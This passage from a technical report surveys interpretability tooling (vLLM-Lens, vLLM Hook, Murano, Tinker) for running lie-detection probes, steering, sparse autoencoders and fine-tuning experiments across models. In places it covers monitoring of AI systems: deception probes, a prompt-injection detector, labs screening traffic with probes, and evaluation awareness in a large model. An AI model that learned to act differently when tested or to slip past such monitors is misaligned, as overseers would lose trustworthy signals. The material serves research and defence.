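The developers tested vLLM-Lens by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta, on one GPU while saving one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which saved no activations.

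They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-play with much larger models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | H100 GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi-K2.5 took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs, or about 71 GPU-minutes, compared with about 4 GPU-minutes for Gemma. A laboratory that can already run a trillion-parameter model could easily spare the compute to test a few probes on it. This matters for alignment because some behaviours may appear only in the largest models. The developers cite earlier work that found signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) in Kimi-K2.5 but not in smaller models.

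The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the comparison, which may have favoured it. They didn't test nnsight's remote execution. They expected the gap with nnsight to close, because a development version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU in a provisional test, though it was 1.9 times slower on four.

That comparison is now out of date, since the developers tested nnsight 0.6.3 and version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026. The 8.1-fold advantage over Transformers will probably last longer, because it comes mostly from vLLM itself. Lin reports that interp-engine, which also uses vLLM by default, has more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

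OrigaMI's slowdown of about 2% on most tasks isn't directly comparable to vLLM-Lens's 20%, because the two tests measured different work. vLLM-Lens copied every token's activations off the GPU, while OrigaMI ran the probe on the GPU and copied only its result, typically a few bytes per request. OrigaMI's approach suits experimenters who already have a probe, but fitting one requires the activations themselves.

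### vLLM Hook

IBM's vLLM Hook lets users specify in a configuration file which activations to capture. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The detector's file names IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and lists 41 of its attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention scores. A component called a worker captures the specified activations, and another called an analyzer turns them into a score.

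The detector needs attention scores, which FlashAttention discards. vLLM Hook saves the queries and keys, which are much smaller than the scores for a long prompt, and uses them to recompute the scores of the 41 heads afterwards.

A file like this fits a harness better than a Python object with hooks attached, because it is easy to store with a run, share, and compare with another version. But the list of heads works for only one model, so each new model needs its own file, and researchers have to find the heads themselves because vLLM Hook doesn't do it.

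Version 1 of IBM's vLLM.hook, from November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs for its three built-in workers. One captures hidden states, one captures queries and keys, and one steers the model. Custom hooks still run only in eager mode. According to the *vLLM.hook* paper, capturing only the last token takes about the same time however long the prompt is, which would suit a linear probe.

### Steering and shared prompts

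Inference engines store the keys and values of tokens they have already processed to avoid recomputing them. With prefix caching, a new request that starts with the same text as an earlier one reuses the stored keys and values. Experiments often trigger this reuse because they send the same prompt to a steered and an unsteered model.

If the steered request comes first, its cached values reflect the steering. An unsteered request that reused them would be partly steered, which would shrink the difference between the two arms. Blum and colleagues list a related limitation of OrigaMI, which can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix. Unless a backend documents how it handles this, researchers comparing steered and unsteered answers should turn prefix caching off.

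A probe that reads activations through a hook misses cached tokens, because the engine doesn't process them again. vLLM's built-in extraction avoids this by storing the hidden states in the same kind of cache as the keys and values, so they remain available when another request reuses the prompt.

### Speed against flexibility

The tools differ mainly in how much of the model they reach:

| Tool | Runs the model with | What it reads | Can it change activations? |
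|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Its own implementations | Many named points | Yes |
| nnsight | Transformers, vLLM or NDIF | Any part's input or output | Yes |
| nnterp | nnsight | Layers, attention and MLPs | Yes |
| vLLM's built-in extraction | vLLM | Hidden states at layers chosen in advance | No |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream | Yes |
| vLLM Hook v1 | vLLM | Hidden states, queries and keys | Yes |
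| interp-engine | vLLM by default | 34 named points | Yes |

vLLM-Lens gives up flexibility for speed. To read anything besides the residual stream, a researcher has to edit its source code, though Cooney expects that coding agents can do this easily. Ko and colleagues likewise warn that capturing too many activations can make an engine too slow to be useful.

A researcher exploring a new idea on 50 transcripts will hardly notice an eightfold difference in speed, and nnsight lets them change the experiment freely. The difference matters once the experiment is settled and has to run on thousands of transcripts for every new model. An experiment that takes one hour in vLLM-Lens could take eight in Transformers.

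A common compromise is to generate the transcripts in vLLM and then reload the model in Transformers to read the activations. This is slow, and Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the two engines' hidden states can cause bugs. It is better to fit a probe on activations from the engine that will later run it. If that isn't possible, the ten-transcript check for recomputed activations can also show whether the two engines agree.

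### Checking that the activations are right

A backend can return activations that look plausible but are wrong. Lin and colleagues at Neuronpedia compared interp-engine with Transformers and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. They found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped fix them. Lin doesn't say how large the errors were or whether they had affected published results, but researchers were already using the software that contained them.

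A text benchmark might not have found these errors. Without steering, OrigaMI's answers match plain vLLM's token for token, which shows that the added code doesn't disturb the model, but not that a probe receives the right layer. Checking the layer requires comparing the activations themselves with a reference, as Lin's scripts do. The scripts are public, and Neuronpedia plans to rerun them periodically.

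nnterp's tests at loading time are cheaper and less thorough. A vector from the wrong layer has the right shape and would pass that test, and Dumas describes them as sanity checks. They do run every time someone loads a model, so they can catch a problem that arrived with yesterday's software update.

### Should a backend declare what it supports?

Text backends in a harness all support roughly the same requests, but activation backends differ from one another, so the harness needs a way to check whether a model can run a given task. The simplest way is for each backend to list what it can do and each task to list what it needs. The harness can then compare the two lists before loading the model.

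If a backend ignores a request for steering, the failure is harder to notice than if it ignores a request for activations. When activations are missing, the scorer finds an empty field and probably stops with an error. Without steering, the model still writes a normal answer, so the researcher gets a complete set of results and may conclude that the steering vector has no effect. This failure is plausible because Inspect already drops or replaces some text settings that a model doesn't accept, occasionally without a warning.

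Several existing tools contain parts of such a system. Models in vLLM have flags for unusual properties, such as having no attention, and the engine uses these flags to decide how to run each model. OrigaMI rejects experiments that name a part the model doesn't expose or that would change a layer based on a later one. Neuronpedia's GPU sizer recommends hardware based on the hook points an experiment needs.

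For the deception probe, a useful declaration would cover these points:

- which hook points the backend can read and which it can change
- whether it covers the model's answer or only the prompt
- whether it returns token IDs with the activations
- the number format, and whether reading a point alters the output
- whether an option forces the engine into a slower mode

The last item matters because a fallback can be slow. Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer, another steering tool for vLLM, lost up to 39% of its throughput when an intervention was too complex for its fast mode.

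A fixed list of hook names can exclude new experiments, as HELM's fixed list of ways to adapt a question did. candle-mi sensibly avoids this by treating any hook name it doesn't recognise as a custom point, which a particular backend may or may not support. A harness could do the same and mark experiments that use custom points as less portable.

The other objection is that a declared capability can be wrong. Llama was widely listed as supported when Transformers 4.54 changed what Llama's layers return. A hand-maintained list would have stayed the same while experiments broke. The backend should therefore test each declared capability when it loads the model, as nnterp does, and remove any that fail. For steering, a simple test is to add a large vector and check that the output changes.

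Declarations seem worth the effort for any suite that has to run on many models, but a researcher with one model and one experiment can run the experiment to find out whether it works.

### When the weights are closed

None of these tools can read the activations of a model that is available only through a company's API. Remote execution on NDIF doesn't change this, because NDIF hosts open models. Some companies also withhold part of the model's text. For example, OpenAI's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Inspect can pass it back to the model, but researchers can't read it.

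The companies themselves run such experiments. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and tests at Anthropic in which probes that need little compute screen real traffic and more compute-intensive checks run only on suspicious requests. Anthropic has also examined models' activations in audits before release. So closed models have the necessary hook points, but outsiders can't reach them.

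An outside researcher can still run the text part of an experiment on a closed model. They can fit the probe on an open model, but probe accuracy varies so much between models that the result is weak evidence about the closed one.

A company could allow more without releasing its weights by accepting an experiment in a restricted format like the intervention graph, running it on its own machines, and returning only the probe's scores. Outsiders would never receive the activations, which the company might fear could help competitors copy the model. The company would have to check submitted experiments for attempts to extract the weights, and the researcher would have to trust that the company ran them correctly. A harness could treat this service as another backend with a short list of declared capabilities.

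## Which parts of an interpretability experiment must be refitted for each model?

An experimenter can send the same text prompts to every model, but a deception probe works only with the model whose activations it was fitted on. Steering vectors and layer numbers are also specific to one model. For each new model, the experimenter has to refit the probe and steering vectors and choose the layers again, and can reuse only the procedure for doing so.

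### Why a probe works on only one model

Each weight in a linear probe applies to one number in the activation vector, but separately trained models arrange their vectors differently. The 500th number in one model's vector has no fixed relation to the 500th number in another's.

If two models' vectors differ in length, using one model's probe on the other causes an error, and the experimenter notices. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared six models. Three of them, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a probe from any of them runs on the other two without an error but returns meaningless probabilities.

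Models also differ in the scale of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much each number in the activation vector varies among texts of the same class, such as true statements. The average variance was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a typical one is about √(0.01 × 4,096) = 6.4 away from its class's average, while the distance in Gemma is roughly 3,900 to 5,200. Adding a steering vector of length 5 would therefore be a large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation vector's length, so the same setting makes the same relative change in both models.

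A sparse autoencoder is also specific to one model. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of many thousands. The table shows which parts an experimenter can reuse and which must be remade.

| Part | Reusable | Specific to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Questions and scenarios | The model's answers, and labels that depend on them |
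| Probe | The type of classifier and the fitting method | Its weights and decision threshold |
| Steering vector | The contrasting texts | The direction and its strength |
| Layer and token | The rule for choosing them | The chosen numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | The training text and settings | The features and their descriptions |

Labels that depend on a model's behavior or beliefs have to be redone for each model, which is easy to overlook because they look like ordinary data. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, where the label records whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On prompts where the user's opinion pushed against the model's answer, different models' labels agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Labels for lies also vary by model, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.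 In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked the model's beliefs by asking each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and keeping only questions that the model answered correctly, a check that has to be repeated for every new model.

### Translating a probe instead of refitting it

An experimenter can sometimes convert an old probe for use on a new model. Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models, computed the rotation that best aligned the models' activations, and applied it to the probe. When the label depended only on the prompt, as with harmful requests, simple converted probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the advantage over chance of probes fitted directly on the new model. On sycophancy, the AUC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

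Sadeghi and Becker used a more flexible linear map, and their probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. In the earlier experiments in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a small Pythia model to a larger one did reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on code and language identification. Retraining them on the larger model restored their performance.

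Refitting a probe is usually better than translating it because refitting takes little data. Alpman and Altun found that a probe fitted directly on the new model matched the translated one after 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. They recommend translation mainly when the original labelled texts are private or lost.

An experiment that uses both a probe and a steering vector should refit both for each new model, fitting and selecting the two directions separately. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects truth or positive sentiment is generally not the one that best steers the model towards it.

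### Murano's steps

Murano is an open-source framework that stores an interpretability experiment as a pipeline, a list of steps that run in order (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026, *MURANO*). Each step declares the named inputs it needs and the named outputs it produces, and the steps exchange these through a shared container called Results.

For a linear probe, one step loads the labelled texts, another called `Record` saves activations, and a third called `Probe` fits a logistic regression. The experimenter can replace the logistic regression with another classifier without changing how the activations are recorded or stored. To use a new model, the experimenter loads it and runs the steps again to produce a new probe.

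Murano also has a standard notation for a component's location. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query that attention head 3 in layer 5 computes at the last token. The common names for the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLPs work across the supported architectures. Murano stores other names as the user writes them, so they may work with only one family of models.

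Most models have a head at a standard address such as layer 5, head 3, but that head can do something completely different in each model. Murano's most useful feature for reruns is the `SelectComponents` step, which saves the components that an earlier analysis picked out. Later steps can read their targets from that saved selection, so on a new model they act on the newly found heads. If the experimenter types the old head's address into a later step, the pipeline may run without an error on an irrelevant head.

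Some steps don't allow this yet. For example, `Record` takes its layer as a setting, so the experimenter has to choose the layer before that step runs or write extra code to choose it.

### What Murano's checks miss

Before each step, Murano checks that the necessary inputs exist and have the declared type. It doesn't check outputs against their declared types. If a step produces the wrong kind of object, the error appears only when a later step reads that object, and may not appear at all if the later step declares no type.

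Murano's `validate()` command checks the whole pipeline without running it, but assumes that the Results container starts empty. This makes it unsuitable for a pipeline that continues from saved activations, where a mistake in the last step may appear only after hours of computation. When saving results, Murano also skips objects that it can't write to disk, usually with a warning.

These checks cover names and types, but not which model produced a value. A probe fitted on Llama 3.1 8B would presumably pass them in a pipeline that runs OLMo 3 7B, and no later step would raise an error because the two models' vectors have the same length. An experimenter can guard against this by saving the checkpoint's hash with every fitted part and comparing it with the loaded model's hash before use.

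### Two reproductions

Bayat Makou and colleagues used Murano to repeat two published studies. The first, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary". The study identified three "name mover" heads that copy this name to the output and two "negative mover" heads that work against it.

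To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token, one head at a time, with that head's output on a corrupted prompt. They measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. Replacing the three name movers reduced the preference most, and replacing the two negative movers increased it most, as the original study reported.

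The original study's claim that "S-inhibition" heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John", held only partly. Disrupting this signal lowered the preference through two of the name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between normal and corrupted prompts, but raised it through the third by 4.9%.

Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages also barely changed the preference, from 3.484 to 3.520, perhaps because other heads can take over. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model needs the name movers.

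The second reproduction used LLaMA-2-13B, in which Marks and Tegmark had found a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Murano recorded the residual stream at layer 14 and computed the direction by subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding it to the residual stream on false statements should make the model more likely to call them true, and subtracting it on true statements should do the opposite. Each score below is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that the change covered.

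| Intervention | Original | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The probe accuracies matched the published ones less closely. Across the 24 that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared, the largest difference was 10.53 percentage points. Both sets of probes were trained on the same model, so a gap of that size between two different models' probes could come partly from details of the code.

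Both reproductions ran on the models from the original studies, so they show that the procedures can be written in Murano but not that the findings hold on other models. Anyone adapting the notebook to a new model would also have to find that model's equivalents of layer 14 and of layers 8 to 14, where the notebook adds the direction.

### Choosing a layer without fooling yourself

An experimenter who doesn't know which layer to use can fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. Using the same test data to pick the layer and compute the final score biases that score.

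Suppose a probe guesses at random on 200 test items, half of them lies. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the model has 80 layers and the probe at each layer guesses independently, the highest of the 80 scores will be about 2.4 standard errors above 50% on average. The best layer would therefore score about 58.6%, even though none of the probes detects anything.

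The bias also grows with the number of layers. With 32 independent layers, the best useless probe would score about 57.3%, so the deeper model would appear to represent lies slightly better. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids giving deeper models this advantage by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. Trying five token positions at each of 80 layers gives 400 candidate probes, and the bias under the same assumptions exceeds 10 points.

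Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the residual stream from the one before. Their probes tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky score. In *Character Information in Language Models*, picking the best of the 12 layers on the test data raised the average accuracy for each task by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that the top three layers in each tested model had nearly the same score.

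Choosing a layer on the same data used to score it can still inflate the score enough to reverse a conclusion. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of brain recordings, which may behave differently from language models. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the model's output turned out to be worse.

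The experimenter can prevent the bias by dividing the transcripts into three groups:

1. Fit a probe at every layer on the first group.
2. Choose the layer with the best score on the second group.
3. Test only that layer's probe on the third group and report the result.

If all 80 probes are useless, the highest-scoring one may still reach 58.6% on the second group of transcripts. Its expected score on the third is 50%, because those transcripts weren't used to choose it. Closely related transcripts should stay in the same group, or the probe could do well on the test by recognising a question from an earlier group.

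When there is too little data for three groups, cross-validation can replace the second. The experimenter divides the training data into, say, five parts, fits on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to choose among 32 layers without using the evaluation sets.

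The best layer can change with the data split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure on 50 different splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 is best in 16 splits, more than any other layer, and layer 29 is best in 13. A shift in the best layer from 29 to 30 on a new model would therefore be weak evidence that the models differ.

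### Equal relative depth

A common shortcut is to use the same relative depth in every model. If a probe worked at the 22nd of 32 layers, the equivalent in an 80-layer model would be the 55th layer. Fixing the depth in advance also avoids the selection bias that comes from testing several layers and choosing the best.

Using a fixed depth often works reasonably well. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 0.44 beforehand, and a later sweep over ten depths showed that its average AUC was within 0.004 of the best in all three models. But Alpman and Altun also obtained good probes with the depth fixed at 0.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies used, the two depths correspond to layers 14 and 18. Good results at one fixed depth therefore aren't evidence that it is the best depth.

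For some properties, both rules would be far off. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines probes for social bias in two small, older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. The probes worked best at layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, probably because individual words revealed the bias. Relative depth is a sensible starting point, but scanning the layers takes only one pass through the model and a few quick fits.

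### Refitting sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders take much more work to refit than probes. Training each one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and each covered a single layer of a model with 2 or 8 billion parameters. An autoencoder's feature numbers are also arbitrary. In a third Murano example, Bayat Makou and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with feature 1466, which responds to the word "California", but feature 1466 of another autoencoder could respond to anything.

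However, their method for finding the feature can be reused. They ran six sentences containing "California" through the autoencoder and ranked eight features by how strongly they responded to that word. They then chose the first one that gave versions of "California" as its top three words when passed to the model's output layer. The strength also has to be found again for each model. At 420, two of the four sample answers contained broken or repeated fragments of words, and at 2,000 all four just repeated "California" or "Sacramento".

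People can't check tens of thousands of new features by hand, so researchers often automate the job. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether these scores depend more on the autoencoder or on how researchers produce them. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied one choice at a time:

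- the collection of texts, or corpus (four options)
- the random draw of example texts (five draws)
- the model that writes the descriptions (two models)
- the wording of the description (three paraphrases)
- the type of autoencoder (three types)

The comparison covered four ways of scoring a feature's description. In "simulation", the scoring model predicts how active the feature is. In "detection", it picks out the texts that activate the feature, and in "fuzzing", it judges whether marked words fit the description. "Purity" measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are about the described concept.

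The table gives the reliability of each score for Apertus-8B. A value of 1 means features keep their scores when the choice changes, and a value near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
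| Describing model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect except on fuzzing scores, but drawing a new random set of examples made all four scores unreliable. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Autoencoder type mattered most for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the corpus for 50%.

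Average scores hid much of this instability. Across the four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, while the ranking of individual features changed. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. With 250 features, the average overlap expected by chance is 10 × 10 / 250 = 0.4 features. An experimenter who picks the ten most interpretable features of a new model for steering would probably get ten different ones from another draw.

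Low reliability across corpora is sometimes expected. For example, a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is weak. The study is limited because it used only one scoring model and one layer in each language model.

van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws before comparing autoencoders. They treat a score as usable only if its reliability is at least 0.5 and the overlap between top features is at least twice what chance would give. For a suite that covers many models, this means fixing the corpus and the describing model, just as a text test fixes its prompt and grader.

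### Baselines that expose artefacts

A refitted part can score well for reasons unrelated to the property the experimenter wants to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists missing baselines among the field's main problems. It recommends comparing each method with simple alternatives such as random directions and single neurons.

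The natural baseline for steering is a random direction that disturbs the model by the same amount as the direction being tested. Any large enough change to the activations alters what a model writes, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that a direction represents honesty. In their tests of steering models to admit ignorance, Sadeghi and Becker matched directions by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. If the honesty direction changes the model's honesty no more than a random direction matched in this way, the experimenter has found nothing specific to honesty.

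Shuffling the labels is an easy way to check the whole probing procedure. The experimenter assigns "lie" and "honest" to the transcripts at random, then repeats the fitting, layer selection and test. The accuracy should be near 50%. If it is 57%, the procedure probably selects the layer on the test data or has some other leak. Unlike the calculation for 80 independent layers, this check uses the model's real, correlated layers.

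Comparing a probe with a classifier that reads only the text shows whether the experiment needs activations. On one set of prompt injections, Alpman and Altun's word-frequency classifier reached an AUC of 0.996, which leaves almost no room for a probe to do better. On a different set, the same approach scored 0.59 and a translated probe scored 0.85, so only the second comparison gives much reason to use activations.

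Probing a copy of the model with random weights shows how accurate a probe can be when the model has learned nothing. *SAEBench* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for probes on a trained model's residual stream and 84% on a random model's. Random layers preserve a lot of information about the input words, so only the ten-point difference reflects what the model learned.

Sparse autoencoders need a similar comparison. Korznikov and colleagues trained some while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These scored nearly as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single features. This is partly because, with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, much as one of 80 useless probes will seem to work.

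*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on trained and untrained models. *SAEBench* reports a clearer difference on most of its other measures, particularly concept detection, so the result depends on the measure.

Random baselines don't reveal whether a probe has learned the wrong property. In the data used to train lie detectors, lies often coincide with something else, such as disobeying an instruction. von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate the two. One uses an instruction to give 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that tracks obedience would label the true answer a lie and the false one honest. They evaluated eight published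 probes on three such tests, and every probe failed at least one. A new probe, trained on data that included such conflicts, passed all three.

These tests can use the same texts for each model, but they have to run again after every refit, because a probe trained on the same data may learn to detect lies in one model and disobedience in the next.

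## What changes when the experiment trains the model?

A training experiment fine-tunes a model, saves a checkpoint, and then tests that checkpoint. In the insecure-code experiment, the test is an ordinary text test with eight questions and a grader, so any of the three harnesses could run it. None of the harnesses does the fine-tuning. Researchers usually write a separate script for that, and the script often works with only one training library.

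### Testing all the arms together

Inspect can already load a LoRA adapter produced in the first stage if the researcher adds its location to the base model's name, as in `vllm/meta-llama/Llama-3-8B:my-adapter`. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models with the same base share one vLLM server, which loads each adapter when the first request for it arrives. The base model can also run on that server without an adapter. One command can therefore evaluate the original model, the control arm and the treated arm on the same questions with the same software.

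Sharing a base also saves space. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up 16 GB, while a rank-16 adapter for all the main matrices in its layers takes up about 84 MB. The base and 18 adapters need about 17.5 GB, compared with 288 GB for 18 fully fine-tuned copies.

Each fully fine-tuned copy also needs its own server, but Inspect keeps only one server address for each base model name. If a researcher serves the control and treated arms at different addresses under the same name, Inspect sends every request to the first address. Both sets of answers then come from one model, as could also happen with Inspect's cache. Serving the arms under different names should prevent this.

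### A backend for training

A model backend lets one test run on many models. Its counterpart for training would let one training script run on many models and on different hardware. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a service for fine-tuning open models, works this way. The script runs on the researcher's own computer, which doesn't need a GPU, and sends four main kinds of request:

| Request | What the service does |
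|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its error (the loss), and computes how a small change to each trainable weight would affect the loss (the gradient) |
| `optim_step` | Uses the gradient to update the weights |
| `sample` | Generates text |
| `save_state` | Saves a checkpoint |

To train once through 6,000 examples of insecure code in batches of 32, the script would send the first two requests 188 times and then save a checkpoint. For the control arm, it would do the same with secure code. Switching base models means changing one string. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models with 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

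The researcher can download the trained weights and test them in Inspect. The general release of Thinking Machines' *Tinker* also added an OpenAI-compatible API for sampling from models, which Inspect supports.

Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026), who develop the open-source training library SkyRL, write that code for a new training method usually runs only on its author's chosen framework, and that moving it to another takes days or weeks, if anyone does it at all. Since February 2026, SkyRL has accepted the requests that Tinker scripts send, so those scripts can run unchanged on a researcher's own GPUs. According to Moritz and Griggs, a SkyRL backend has to supply model creation, the forward and backward pass, sampling, the optimizer step, and checkpointing. TuFT, from AgentScope, also accepts Tinker's requests, and researchers use it by pointing Tinker's client at the TuFT server's address.

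Researchers may need to move a script off Tinker because the service retires models. It dropped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B and a version of Qwen3-235B on 12 June 2026. One of the two recommended replacements for Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.6-27B, was due to retire on 23 October. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* advises customers to avoid depending on any specific model. That is reasonable for a company building a product, but a researcher repeating an old experiment needs the original model. They can download it and train it themselves with SkyRL.

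Servers that accept similar requests don't all offer the same options. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, while Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server that can also train a model's full weights. Baseten has a call with the same name as the one that starts a Tinker run, but the documented arguments for Baseten's call don't include the optimizer or the parts of the model to train.

### What the common requests leave open

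Two scripts can send the same sequence of requests and still train a model differently, for example by training different weights. In Tinker, the researcher chooses an adapter's rank (32 by default) and can switch training on or off for the attention layers, the MLPs and the unembedding, which turns the last layer's output into token probabilities. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used rank 16 on seven matrices per layer for one group of models and rank 8 on only two attention matrices for another. Tinker's switches can't select just those two matrices, because they apply to the attention layers as a whole.

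The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is hard to interpret without knowing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Thinking Machines' *What's new* introduces an optimizer called Dimuon, which needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times as high as that of the more common AdamW. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, Tinker's AdamW is identical to PyTorch's except that it has no weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) by default. A recipe that relies on the defaults therefore applies weight decay in PyTorch but not in Tinker.

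The chat format matters more when training a model on example conversations than when testing it, because the training script must also mark which tokens the model should learn to produce. An ordinary chat template can't do this, so Thinking Machines' *Rendering* describes separate code for each model family. By default, the model learns only from the last reply in each conversation, and training on every reply would be a different training method even with the same data.

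The training and testing formats can also differ. Tinker's Llama 3 format leaves out a line about the model's knowledge cutoff that Hugging Face's template adds to the system message. If a researcher trains a model in the first format and tests it in the second, that line will appear in every test but never in training. Some models have one format for answering directly and another for reasoning first, as Thinking Machines shows for Qwen3.5. If a researcher trains in one and tests in the other, the switch in format could cause part of any change in behaviour.

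In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at a task, an environment scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The software that generates these attempts often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even when both use the same weights. Thinking Machines warns that this can make RL runs unstable or cause them to fail.

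The environment, including any tools, sandboxes and graders, stays in the researcher's own code. If that code converts the model's answer to text and back into tokens, the tokens may change. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that training then updates the model on a sequence it never generated, usually without an error message.

Training tools can ignore settings, as model providers do in text tests. For example, the program retrain runs training from a configuration file, but it ignores the file's choice of inference engine and attention kernel when the user selects Tinker.

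### What to record

A text test needs a record of the task, the model and the settings. A training experiment needs that for its second stage, and the following for its first:

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint, with a content hash | The same name may refer to different weights |
| Training data and their order | Someone may correct or reshuffle the dataset |
| Recipe, including the loss, optimizer, learning rate, trainable weights and chat format | Another library may fill the gaps with different defaults |
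| Random seeds | Nobody can separate the effect of the data from chance |
| Training code and software versions | An update may change the calculation |
| Stopping rule | A reader can't tell whether the researcher stopped at a convenient moment |

The name of a training method isn't enough to describe the recipe, because versions of the same method can give different results. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other, and added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. For one of the behaviours they tried to train, five of six runs succeeded with this term and none succeeded without it. Without the term, the software couldn't find an answer in 70% of the models' responses.

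It is easy to record only some of the seeds a training run uses. In Thinking Machines' `ServiceClient`, the `seed` setting controls how an adapter is initialized, and Tinker uses a random value if the researcher leaves it empty. The researcher's own script determines the order of the examples, so shuffling needs a second seed.

The stopping rule should include the planned length of the run. Many recipes lower the learning rate gradually towards the end, so a checkpoint from step 300 of a 1,000-step run differs from the last checkpoint of a 300-step run. Resuming an interrupted run can also change its results. Tinker can reload a checkpoint with or without the optimizer's state, which includes a running average of past gradients. If the researcher reloads only the weights, that average restarts from zero.

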